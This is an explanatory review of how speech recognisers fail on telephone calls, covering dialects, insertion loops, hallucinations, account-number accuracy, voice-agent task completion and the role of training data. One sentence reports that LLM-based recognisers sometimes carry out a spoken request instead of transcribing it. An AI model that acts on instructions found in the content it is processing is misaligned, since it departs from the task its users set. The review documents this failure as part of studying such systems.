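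Researchers could measure the combined effect with the same four-way comparison used for noise and a narrow band, testing dialect and standard speech before and after the same telephone processing. The interaction is the number of points the line adds to the error rate for the dialect minus the number it adds for the standard language. Ideally, the same people would record both varieties, which would keep the voices and microphones constant. Reading identical sentences in two accents would isolate pronunciation, and free conversation would add differences in words and grammar. Researchers would also need to accept valid dialect spellings, because counting them as errors would inflate the error rate on clean audio and could hide some of the line's effect.

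High error rates on clean speech can distort the interaction in another way. Whisper large-v3 gets roughly 85% of words right in Modern Standard Arabic and 55% in Lebanese. If a telephone line made it miss a tenth of those correct words in each variety, it would lose 8.5 points in the standard language and 5.5 in Lebanese. The interaction would be −3 points even though the proportional loss was the same. Researchers should therefore also report the share of previously correct words that the model misses over the telephone.

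Researchers could run a first version of this experiment on existing recordings. Khaled and colleagues have released 8,925 clips with transcripts, covering all nine of their Arabic varieties. Researchers could check that the clips contain sound above 4,000 Hz, pass them through a narrowband filter and a mobile codec, and run the same models on the original and processed clips. A later test on real calls should assign phones and networks to speakers at random, because otherwise errors caused by weak reception in a region could be mistaken for an effect of its dialect.

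## What kinds of mistakes do the models make, and what do they cost?

Two recognisers with similar word error rates can make very different mistakes. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of the audio in English recordings, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 58.9% and Whisper small 57.8%. Most of the words Whisper added came from repeating phrases over and over, which wav2vec 2.0 almost never did.

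### Equal error rates, different failures

Suppose a caller tells a bank, "please move fifty pounds to my savings account today". Each transcript below has one error in nine words, a WER of 11%.

| Output | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| move fifty pounds to my savings account today | Deletion | None |
| please move fifteen pounds to my savings account today | Substitution | Wrong amount |
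| please don't move fifty pounds to my savings account today | Insertion | Opposite instruction |

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, give a similar example, in which "no I can" becomes "no I can't".

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live dictation systems on English messages read by one speaker. In a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had similar error rates, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's to 8.8%, because Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe only 1%. Whispering is rare on customer-service calls, but a buyer would not have expected this difference from the quiet-room scores alone. The difference also appeared in studio recordings of 107 other speakers, where whispering raised Zoom's error rate from 0.9% to 25.0% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's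 from 1.3% to 2.1%.

### How the decoder affects the mistakes

A CTC model labels each step of audio without looking at the text it has already produced, while a text-generating decoder predicts each token y from the audio x and all the tokens before it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_i P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x).$$

If the audio is unclear, the earlier text has more influence on the next token. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third repetition becomes more likely, and the decoder can get stuck in a loop. A CTC model cannot get stuck in this way. It also writes at most one character per step, so at 20 milliseconds per step, a two-second clip yields at most 100 characters.

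The test with 30% of the audio silenced shows how much the designs differ.

| Model | Decoder | WER | Inserted words | Share from loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | CTC | 58.9% | – | under 2% |
| Whisper small | Text-generating | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Text-generating | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | Large language model | 38.4% | 10,187 | about half |
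| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Large language model | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Large language model | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

Qwen3-ASR also generates text token by token, so this design does not make loops inevitable. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to audio compression. Granite compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model, while Qwen3-ASR compresses it only lightly. But the models were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression.

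Loops can also occur on undamaged recordings. Whisper large-v3 transcribed a sentence about an officer named Boyd as "the 1st day of" over and over. It inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken with Indian accents, compared with 1.0 for American accents. The smaller Whisper medium inserted only 1.5 per 100 on the same Indian-accented clips. Loops made up 43% of large-v3's insertions on those clips, or roughly 210 words across 511 clips, so a few clips could account for most of the looped words.

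Recognisers built on large language models also make other kinds of mistakes. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) identifies unintended translation, large deletions and "instruction execution", in which the model acts on a spoken request instead of transcribing it.

### Missing words and wrong words

A missing word can be harder to notice than a wrong one. If a caller says "do not cancel the card" and the model drops "not", the result is still a normal English sentence. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro dropped at least the last three words from four of the 16 whispered messages, leaving no visible gap in the text. Zoom had a similar error rate on those messages but never cut off an ending.

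CTC models can easily omit words because the blank label lets them output nothing for an unclear stretch of audio. Text-generating decoders can also skip speech or stop too early. Some deletions happen before the recogniser receives the audio, because many applications first run a voice activity detector, a program that looks for speech and can discard everything else. When Mansoor and colleagues added one such detector, Silero, to Whisper, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN, it was 10.7%. They did not test either detector on telephone audio.

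Substitutions are more common than deletions in ordinary conditions. Across ten sets of recordings in languages other than English, the dictation systems replaced 8% to 13% of words, left out 2% to 6% and added about 1%. Every design makes substitutions, but the kind tends to differ. A CTC model without a language model may spell the sounds approximately and produce a non-word. A text-generating decoder tends to produce familiar words, so it may write a plausible alternative, which a reader is less likely to question than a garbled word. Whisper large-v3, for instance, changed the name "Kimberley Macdonald" to "kim ming mcdonnell".

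### Invented text

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) distinguishes hallucinations from phonetic errors by whether the output has any connection with the speech. Transcribing "paid" as "pay" is a phonetic error, while transcribing "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you", an example from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), is a hallucination. Text-generating decoders are prone to hallucinations because they can continue with likely text when the audio gives them little information.

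The easiest way to measure invented text is to use recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper often produced the same phrases in response to these recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the inputs from that study. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports much higher rates for the same model on two other collections of sounds, 75.0% of the test recordings in one and 95.2% in the other. Newer recognisers have this problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the noise files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.

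These rates matter for calls with a separate channel for each speaker, because the caller's channel contains only silence or background noise while the agent talks. A voice activity detector can remove those stretches, but it may also remove quiet speech. Barański and colleagues instead delete the recurring phrases after transcription, but on a service call, a filter that deletes "thank you" would also delete it when a speaker actually said it.

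Hallucinations are much rarer in recordings that contain speech. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues found them in about 1% of Whisper transcripts. About 38% of those hallucinations were potentially harmful or misleading.

In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report one of the few measurements on simulated telephone audio. They tested a CTC model and a transducer, which labels audio step by step but also uses the text it has already written. The recordings came from WildASR, Tay and colleagues' test set, whose telephone versions use G.711 and GSM. The codecs raised the CTC model's error rate from 7.9% to 9.2% and the transducer's from 7.1% to 7.4%.

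To look for hallucinations, the team first flagged transcripts that differed greatly from the reference, most of which shared no four-word sequence with it. On telephone audio, the flagged share rose from 0.3% to 0.5% for the CTC model and stayed at 0.5% for the transducer. Across all conditions, a language model classified only one of the CTC model's 185 flagged transcripts and eight of the transducer's 116 as fluent inventions. Allowing for unflagged cases, the transducer's hallucination rate would be around 0.4%, but that estimate is based on very few examples. Both models had trained on telephone conversations, so these low rates may not apply to models trained on little telephone speech.

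Tay and colleagues tested seven other systems, including Whisper large-v3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives their average error rates on conversations, as WER for English and CER for the other languages.

| Condition | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| G.711 | 20.5% | 16.9% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| GSM | 22.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 47.6% |
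| Short bursts of noise | 87.6% | 24.9% | 138.7% | 140.5% |

In the last condition, the team inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. Each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, so together they added at most two seconds of noise to a recording and removed no words. Average error rates above 100% mean that some systems added a lot of text, though one or two systems may have added most of it. On read sentences, the same bursts raised error rates by only 2.5 to 6.8 points.

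### Wrong languages and error rates above 100%

A multilingual decoder that picks the wrong language at the start may get nearly every word wrong. A CTC model whose output layer contains only one language's letters cannot switch to another script, although it can still misspell foreign words.

In the dictation test, Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, even when the team had selected Urdu. Zoom, which had no Urdu setting, wrote 19 of the 20 in Latin letters. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, so many of the words may have been correct apart from the script. Ordinary WER still counts them as errors, and a customer-service agent who reads only Urdu script could not use the transcript.

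Mansoor and colleagues also joined English clips to clips in other languages. When only English was selected, their own installation of Whisper translated the other language into English in 18% of these recordings. These transcripts have no visible gap, so a reader may not realise that the caller changed languages. However, the speaker changed along with the language, so the recordings are only a rough substitute for a caller who mixes two languages.

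In Voice of India, GPT-4o mini Transcribe has an error rate of 295.9% in Gujarati and 167.8% in Malayalam. Each reference word can count as substituted or deleted only once, so those errors cannot add up to more than 100%. The rest must be insertions:

$$\frac{I}{N}=\mathrm{WER}-\frac{S+D}{N}\ge \mathrm{WER}-1.$$

In Gujarati, the model therefore inserted at least 196 words for every 100 that people said. A small share of the clips could account for this. Suppose there are 100 clips of 15 words each. If 95 of them have an error rate of 20% and the other five contain about 830 errors each, the overall rate is 296%. Recalculating the rate with a cap on the errors counted per clip would show whether this happened.

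AssemblyAI's Universal model shows a different pattern, with error rates between 101% and 108% in six languages. Writing in the wrong language or script could produce such scores without any loops, because nearly every word would count as a substitution. Bhogale and colleagues attribute both systems' extreme scores to failed language detection and hallucinations, but do not say how much each contributed. GPT-4o Transcribe's 98.2% error rate in Gujarati is also hard to interpret, because an empty transcript would score 100%.

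### Names, amounts and account numbers

People who call a bank or a clinic usually have to give a name or number so the agent can find their record. Context helps a model recover an unclear "Monday", but not an unclear digit in an account number, where any digit could follow any other. If a model gets each digit right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-digit number right only 82% of the time, and a 16-digit card number 72% of the time. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, so software can detect many mistakes and ask the caller to repeat the number, but it can't check surnames or amounts this way.

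These words are too rare in most transcripts to affect WER much. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words in the English dictation test. Deepgram's Nova-3 got 81.4% of name words right, compared with 91.1% of other words, but this gap added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

Voice Code Bench directly measures how well models preserve values such as phone numbers, file paths and commands. Besimple AI built it from 300 recordings of people speaking English in workplace scenarios, with 1,482 marked values. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Whisper therefore lost about 188 values and Parakeet about 314. A language model scores the transcripts and accepts any unambiguous form of a value, so writing "seven"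 for "7" does not explain the difference.

The recordings in Voice Code Bench are not telephone speech, and callers rarely dictate file paths. A telephone line could change the ranking, because models have little context for telling "F" from "S" in a spelled surname. The data and scoring code are public, so researchers could pass the clips through a telephone codec and count how many more values each model gets wrong.

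### Completing a task by voice

*τ-Voice* tests whether automated agents can do what a caller asks. Its 278 tasks cover shops, airlines and telecom companies. A task counts as complete only if the agent leaves the right records in the database and gives the caller the required information. A language model plays the caller with a synthetic voice. The clean condition has American accents and no background noise, while the realistic one has varied accents, noise, missing audio and interruptions.

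| System | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

The paper does not isolate the effect of telephone compression, because even the clean condition uses G.711 at 8 kHz. The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent on clean speech combines any effect of compression with the difference between the models. GPT-4.1 is only three points ahead of that agent, so much of the gap may come from reasoning. Rerunning the clean condition with wideband audio would measure the effect of compression.

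On the shop tasks, the voice agents averaged 55% in the clean condition. Adding accents alone lowered this to 44%, adding interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour lowered it to 47%, and adding noise along with muffled and missing audio lowered it to 51%.

Two people reviewed 91 failed conversations and identified the first serious error in each. That error was a transcription error by the agent in 10 of 43 failures on tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, even with clean speech. It was also a transcription error in 16 of 48 failures on tasks that most agents could do only with clean speech. Faulty reasoning was at least as common in both groups. Agents often failed the identity check because they got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out. One wrong letter could stop an agent from completing anything the caller wanted after that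 check.

The tested agents date from late 2025 and early 2026. *DuplexWorld* (August 2026) describes current voice agents as far more capable, so today's systems probably have higher completion rates than these.

### Does WER predict these failures?

Word error rate (WER) distinguishes very good systems from very bad ones, and hallucinations tend to rise with it. Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify transcripts as hallucinated or not. The smallest Whisper models made more errors and hallucinated more than the large ones. Hallucinations also increased as the recordings became less like audiobooks, with a correlation of 0.91.

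When error rates are similar, WER is a much weaker guide to how often a model hallucinates. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19.2% on medical conversations and 18.8% on US Supreme Court recordings, but the judge found hallucinations in 4.5% of the medical clips and 15.4% of the court clips. On a set of conversational speech, a CTC model based on XLSR-53, the predecessor of XLS-R, had a much higher WER than Whisper large-v3 (43.4% versus 15.5%) but hallucinated in fewer clips (6.2% versus 7.9%).

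Tay and colleagues found even larger mismatches between error rates and hallucination rates. On very short Japanese clips, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 154.1%, but the judge found hallucinations in only 9.4% of them. On clips that mixed Chinese with English, Deepgram's Nova-2 had an error rate of 33.7%, but the judge found hallucinations in 68.4% of them.

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on how a study defines hallucination and on who or what judges the transcripts. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of the transcripts that Atwany and colleagues checked, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent text that was substantially off-topic, which partly explains why their rates are so low. Checking whether an account number is correct requires much less judgement than deciding whether a transcript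 contains a hallucination.

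## How does the choice of training data cause the mismatch?

XLS-R, MMS and Omnilingual ASR learn in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning, and either stage can lack telephone speech. If pre-training included no calls, the network may represent a telephone "s" much like a pause. If only fine-tuning lacked them, it may represent the "s" well but link it to the wrong letter. Whisper learned from transcribed audio in a single stage, so this distinction doesn't apply to it.

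In a 2021 experiment, a model trained without phone calls in either stage got 28.9% of words wrong on telephone conversations, while the same kind of model trained with calls in both stages got 10.8% wrong.

### Calls in pre-training, fine-tuning or both

Hsu and colleagues ran that experiment with three kinds of English: 960 hours of audiobooks, 452 hours of TED talks and about 2,300 hours of telephone calls from Switchboard and Fisher. They upsampled the calls to 16 kHz and pre-trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on each of the seven possible combinations. They then fine-tuned each model three times, each time on ten transcribed hours of one kind of speech. The table gives WER on Switchboard calls for five of the seven combinations.

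| Pre-training audio | Fine-tuned on audiobooks | Fine-tuned on TED talks | Fine-tuned on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 36.5% | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| TED talks | 34.6% | 35.7% | 18.7% |
| Audiobooks and TED talks | 28.9% | 29.7% | 15.6% |
| Calls | 19.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| All three | 16.9% | 17.4% | 10.8% |

Adding untranscribed calls to pre-training cut the error rate from 28.9% to 16.9%, even though every transcript still came from audiobooks. Using ten hours of transcribed calls, with no calls in pre-training, cut it from 28.9% to 15.6%. The benefits of the two remedies partly overlap, since they remove 12.0 and 13.3 points separately but only 18.1 together.

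All the models used a language model built on text from the test domain. For the Switchboard test, that text was conversational, so even a recogniser trained only on audiobooks had some information about what callers are likely to say. Without this language model, the models with no calls in their training data would probably have done worse.

Adding the calls also increased the pre-training audio from about 1,400 hours to 3,700. More audio helps even when it isn't telephone speech. For example, adding TED talks to audiobooks lowered the error rate from 36.5% to 28.9%. Hsu and colleagues therefore ran a control that fixed pre-training audio at 450 hours, varied the mix of TED talks and audiobooks, and tested on audiobooks. After fine-tuning on TED talks, the error rate was 23.1% when pre-training used only TED talks and 15.7% when it used only audiobooks. Similarity to the test data therefore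 matters even when the quantity is fixed. The lowest rate, 14.2%, came from three-quarters audiobooks and one-quarter TED talks, so it also helps if some of the pre-training audio resembles the fine-tuning data.

That control had no calls in pre-training, so we can't use it to tell how much of the 12-point improvement on Switchboard came from telephone speech and how much came from extra hours. The row for calls alone suggests that most of it came from telephone speech. Pre-training on 2,300 hours of calls gave 19.3%, compared with 28.9% for 1,400 hours of audiobooks and TED talks, and the 900 extra hours are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly ten points.

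Adding a small amount of matching audio to pre-training reduces errors much less than adding a large amount. In another test on audiobooks, Hsu and colleagues pre-trained on 450 hours of TED talks plus varying amounts of audiobooks. Adding 10 hours of audiobooks lowered the error rate from 23.1% to 21.8%, while 100 hours lowered it to 18.8% and 960 hours to 13.2%. Measured in hours, the BABEL calls make up a smaller share of the pre-training data for XLS-R and MMS than even the 10 hours of audiobooks did in this test.

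Hsu and colleagues also pre-trained a larger model on the same calls, 60,000 hours of audiobooks, and sentences read by volunteers. It got 13.0% of words wrong on Switchboard after fine-tuning on audiobooks and 7.7% after fine-tuning on calls. A recogniser trained on audiobooks in an earlier study got 27.5% wrong, so they calculate that pre-training on untranscribed calls closes 73% of the gap between 27.5% and 7.7%. On two other sets of calls, the figures are 66% and 72%. But the earlier recogniser had no pre-training, so these percentages also include the benefit of pre-training on audiobooks. In the smaller experiment, where both models had pre-training, adding calls closed 12.0 points of an 18.1-point gap, or 66%, which still includes the effect of the extra hours of audio.

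### Training only on calls

A model that Hsu and colleagues pre-trained and fine-tuned only on calls matched the best result on Switchboard, but it failed on wideband speech. Its error rate was 94.4% on audiobooks, 94.5% on Common Voice and above 99% on TED talks, newspaper sentences and European Parliament speeches.

The model failed this way only when both pre-training and fine-tuning used narrowband audio. When it was pre-trained on calls and fine-tuned on ten hours of audiobooks, its error rate on audiobooks was 20.4%. When it was pre-trained on audiobooks and fine-tuned on calls, the error rate was 17.9%.

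The mismatch probably comes from the upper half of the frequency range. Upsampled calls contain no energy above 4,000 Hz, so a network trained only on them never learns to process it, while wideband training audio includes many vowels and pauses with little energy in that range. This could explain why a model trained only on audiobooks still gets most words right on calls, with an error rate of 36.5%.

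An older result that Hsu and colleagues reproduce fits this explanation. A recogniser trained on the transcribed Switchboard and Fisher calls got only 7.9% of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech test set and 20.4% on the harder one, but the researchers had first downsampled the test audio to 8 kHz. That recogniser was also trained on some 200 times as much transcribed speech as the model that failed, so the downsampling may not fully explain its lower error rate. A direct test would be to downsample the audiobooks for the model that failed. If its error rate dropped sharply, the unfamiliar upper band was the cause. A company that trains a recogniser entirely on narrowband calls should run a similar check before its callers move to wideband lines.

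### Is it the words or the sound?

Calls differ from audiobooks in vocabulary as well as sound. In *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2022), Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues tried to separate the two with a speech synthesiser. They had one synthetic voice read transcripts of LibriSpeech audiobooks and Switchboard phone calls. They pre-trained a model on each set of recordings, fine-tuned both models on ten hours of real audiobooks and tested them on other audiobooks. The two sets of recordings shared a voice and involved no telephone line, so they differed mainly in their text.

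The error rate was 37.1% after pre-training on the audiobook text and 39.7% after pre-training on the Switchboard text, a relative rise of 7%. Adding the much larger Fisher transcripts left it at 39.7%. Sanabria and colleagues compare this with the 96.2% relative rise they report for an earlier study by Hsu and colleagues, which replaced real audiobooks with real calls in pre-training. They infer that a large part of the loss comes from acoustics, not vocabulary.

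| Pre-training material | Audiobooks | Calls | Added points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech, one voice | 37.1% | 39.7% | 2.6 | 7% |
| Real recordings | 10.5% | 20.4% | 9.8 | 93% |

The second row uses the error rates that Hsu and colleagues published, which give 93%, close to the 96.2% quoted. The two relative rises have very different baselines. Pre-training on one synthetic voice produces a much weaker recogniser than pre-training on real speech, so a rise of a few points is small relative to its error rate of 37%. Changing the vocabulary raises the error rate by about a quarter as many points as changing the recordings does, but only about a thirteenth as much in relative terms.

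Sanabria and colleagues did not vary the acoustics, leaving that for future work. They also trained the feature encoder on real audiobooks and then kept it fixed, so it could not adapt to other audio. The loss that vocabulary doesn't explain could come from the narrow band, the codec or background noise, but also from speakers, hesitations, rhythm and swallowed syllables. The same study shows that some of these matter. Raising the number of synthetic voices from one to 100 cut the error rate from 54.1% to 39.3% when the team trained the whole network from scratch. Shuffling the words of synthetic speech raised the error rate only from 35.5% to 36.5%, while shuffling the individual speech sounds raised it to 46.6%.

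The study is therefore good evidence that the vocabulary of pre-training audio matters little, but only weak evidence that the telephone channel accounts for the rest. To test the channel's effect directly, researchers could pre-train one model on unaltered audiobooks and another on the same recordings passed through a telephone filter and codec.

Vocabulary can matter much more in fine-tuning. In *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents*, Boonpramuk, Voravuthikunchai and Bunyang (2026) adapted a small Canary model to Thai. After training on 1,593 hours of public Thai recordings, the model had a character error rate (CER) of 23.3% on telephone speech. Adding about 70 hours of real and simulated telephone speech lowered this to 9.0%, but the CER was still 17.0% on names and addresses spoken over the telephone. Training on about 94 hours of such recordings reduced that to 3.8%. The model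 had already been trained on telephone speech, so the channel is unlikely to explain this second improvement. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, so many of the names and addresses had probably occurred in training. Accuracy might improve less on ones that had not.

### General pre-training with plenty of transcribed calls

The ten-hour experiments show how pre-training affects accuracy when transcripts are scarce. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Pretrained Representations for End-to-End Speech Recognition* tested features from networks pre-trained on audiobooks with about 260 hours of transcribed Switchboard calls, and found only a modest improvement. Compared with filterbank features, HuBERT features reduced the error rate by 13% on Switchboard and 30% on TED talks, while wav2vec 2.0 features reduced it by 6% and 17%. TED talks are wideband and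 more carefully spoken than phone calls, and either difference could explain the larger benefit. Of the nine feature sets, HuBERT's was the best on Switchboard but the worst on CALLHOME.

The speaking style of pre-training audio may matter even when the audio is wideband. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) tested how well networks' representations distinguish spoken words. AV-HuBERT, pre-trained on TED videos, did better on Switchboard than all the other networks in its size class. Those other networks, most of them pre-trained on read speech, did better on audiobooks than on Switchboard.

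Fine-tuning the whole network can make general pre-training more useful. *Lattice-Free MMI Adaptation Of Self-Supervised Pretrained Acoustic Models* (2020) used 300 hours of Switchboard to fine-tune a network pre-trained on audiobooks. Its error rate was 9.4% on Switchboard and 18.2% on CALLHOME, slightly lower than the 9.8% and 19.3% of the best listed recogniser without pre-training.

In *Efficient Utilization of Large Pre-Trained Models for Low Resource ASR*, Vieting, Lüscher and colleagues (2022) compared general pre-training directly with telephone pre-training. They fine-tuned the models on 219 hours of Vietnamese calls or 177 hours of German calls, then tested them on a separate set of telephone conversations between doctors, patients and interpreters.

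| Pre-training | Vietnamese | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| Roughly 1,000 hours of calls in three languages | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| XLSR-53, 56,000 hours in 53 languages | 29.4% | 17.9% |
| XLSR-53, then the calls | 27.4% | 17.8% |

A small collection of calls was about as useful as 56,000 hours of general speech. Using both lowered the error rate by two points in Vietnamese and hardly at all in German. Part of the Vietnamese improvement came from a change in how the team handled the sampling rate. The team had modified XLSR-53's first layer to accept 8 kHz audio directly, but upsampling the calls instead lowered the error rate from 29.4% to 28.8%.

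To save memory, Vieting and colleagues used only the first eight of the network's 24 Transformer layers in this comparison. Keeping 18 layers and training only the last eight lowered a Vietnamese error rate from 27.6% to 19.4%. That improvement is much larger than any that came from changing the pre-training data, excluding the gain from having pre-training at all. A limited fine-tuning setup can therefore easily make a pre-trained model look unsuitable for calls.

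### Air traffic control radio

Training data can match the bandwidth of the target audio and still be out of domain. Air traffic control uses noisy radio channels, a strict vocabulary and fast speech in many accents, none of which is typical of pre-training audio. In *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain-Shifted ASR?*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 model on 11 hours from one of two public radio collections. Both consist of 8 kHz recordings, which the team upsampled.

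| Fine-tuned on | Tested on LDC-ATCC | Tested on UWB-ATCC |
|---|---|---|
| LDC-ATCC | 25.0% | 64.1% |
| UWB-ATCC | 54.6% | 21.9% |

Switching from either collection to the other more than doubled the error rate, although the task and sampling rate stayed the same. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues attribute poor transfer between airports to differences in accent, speaking rate, audio quality and vocabulary. Call centres at two companies could differ in the same ways.

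The benchmark also indirectly tests the effect of the telephone speech in XLS-R's training data. The team fine-tuned several models on 32 hours of radio from London and Iceland. The scores below were obtained without an extra language model.

| Pre-trained model | London | Iceland | Noisy radio from other airports (ATCO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours of audiobooks | 9.3% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
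| wav2vec 2.0, about 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 6.8% | 8.8% | 34.6% |
| XLS-R, 436,000 hours | 8.4% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

XLS-R's pre-training included telephone speech and many accents, but it did worse than the model trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. Unlike XLS-R, the audiobook model had already learned to transcribe English before the radio fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on a more varied 132 hours of radio, the gap between their error rates on the noisy recordings nearly disappeared (23.3% for the audiobook model and 22.8% for XLS-R). Varying the fine-tuning data therefore made more difference there than the choice between these two models. But the more varied data raised the audiobook model's error rate on London radio from 6.8% to 9.3%, because much of the added speech did not resemble that test.

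### Krutrim's customer-service calls

*Responsible ASR*, by Godambe and colleagues at the Indian AI company Krutrim, compares these choices on real 8 kHz customer-service calls about urban transport. The team had 50 hours of transcribed calls for training in each language, Hindi and Indian-accented English. The test calls, 21 hours in English and 8 hours in Hindi, involve agents who do not appear in the transcribed training data.

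The team also pre-trained its own encoder on 100,000 hours of untranscribed customer-support calls in several languages. The encoder is a 94-million-parameter Conformer, which is a Transformer with added convolutional layers. Its pre-training method, BEST-RQ, hides 400-millisecond stretches of audio and trains the network to predict a label for each hidden step. A fixed random projection assigns the labels from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so the method doesn't require transcripts or a learned codebook.

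| Model | Training on customer-service calls | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None | 28.7% | 49.2% |
| NeMo | None | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Data2Vec_AQC | None | – | 43.7% |
| Google's telephone recogniser | Unknown | 27.2% | 36.9% |
| Conformer without pre-training | 50 hours | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| MMS 300M | 50 hours | 27.3% | 31.5% |
| MMS 1B, adapters only | 50 hours | 28.9% | 29.4% |
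| NeMo | 50 hours | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Krutrim's encoder | 50 hours, plus 100,000 untranscribed | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The NeMo models are separate English and Hindi recognisers from NVIDIA, and Data2Vec_AQC is an open model for Indian languages. Godambe and colleagues attribute the high error rates of the unmodified open models mainly to training on read, wideband speech. That explanation is incomplete for NeMo's English model. NVIDIA's *STT En Fast Conformer-Transducer Large* lists Fisher and Switchboard among the model's training data, yet the model got 29.5% of words wrong, slightly more than Whisper. Training on the American calls in those datasets evidently did not prepare it well for Indian accents and the vocabulary of an Indian transport service.

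The cleanest comparison is between Krutrim's encoder and the Conformer without pre-training, which have the same size, design and transcribed data. Pre-training on calls lowered the error rate from 24.1% to 15.4% in English and from 28.9% to 19.0% in Hindi. The comparison doesn't show whether pre-training on 100,000 hours of wideband speech would have lowered error rates as much.

### Agents and customers

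The averages conceal a large difference between the two people on the line.

| Model | English, agents | English, customers | Hindi, agents | Hindi, customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, untouched | 27.5% | 30.3% | 47.2% | 53.2% |
| Google's telephone recogniser | 25.0% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Conformer without pre-training | 18.7% | 30.9% | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| MMS 1B, adapters only | 26.6% | 32.4% | 27.4% | 34.6% |
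| NeMo, fine-tuned | 13.2% | 17.8% | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| Krutrim's encoder | 13.0% | 18.4% | 16.2% | 24.2% |

Every model in the study transcribes customers less accurately than agents, except unmodified NeMo in Hindi. The agent and customer figures for that model are probably swapped, because its overall score is consistent with them only if they are. Godambe and colleagues explain that agents usually work in quiet offices, while customers call from noisy places.

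Noise alone can't explain the gap, because the gap grows after training. In Hindi, it is 6.0 points for Whisper without fine-tuning but 16.8 for the Conformer without pre-training. Agents repeat greetings and policies, and they supply about 60% of the transcribed hours in English and 66% in Hindi. A model can learn those phrases from 50 hours of calls even if it learns little about the telephone channel.

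The Conformer's advantage over the unmodified models therefore comes almost entirely from the agents' speech. On customers, it is no better than Whisper in English (30.9% and 30.3%) and level with Google in Hindi (39.7% and 39.9%). In Hindi, it is 4.5 points better than MMS 1B on agents but 5.1 points worse on customers, whose voices and surroundings vary more, so the two models appear tied overall. General pre-training helped with the parts of the calls that fixed phrases don't cover.

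The team added more customer speech to the training data by using pseudo-labels, which are transcripts produced by a model. The fine-tuned NeMo model and Krutrim's encoder both transcribed 5,000 hours of customer recordings. The team kept only recordings on which the two transcripts differed by less than 20%, leaving 747 hours of English and 550 of Hindi. Training on these recordings lowered the overall error rate of Krutrim's encoder to 12.3% in English and 16.6% in Hindi, and NeMo's to 13.2% and 19.7%. In English, the difference between the encoder's error rates for agents and customers shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 2.8. The filter favours recordings that both models already handle well, so it probably removes many of the noisiest customer recordings.

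### How far the Krutrim result supports telephone pre-training

Godambe and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning MMS fails to capture the characteristics of narrowband speech. However, they trained only adapters for the 1-billion-parameter version. Adapters are small modules inserted into a network whose own weights stay fixed, and they may be too limited to adjust to a new channel.

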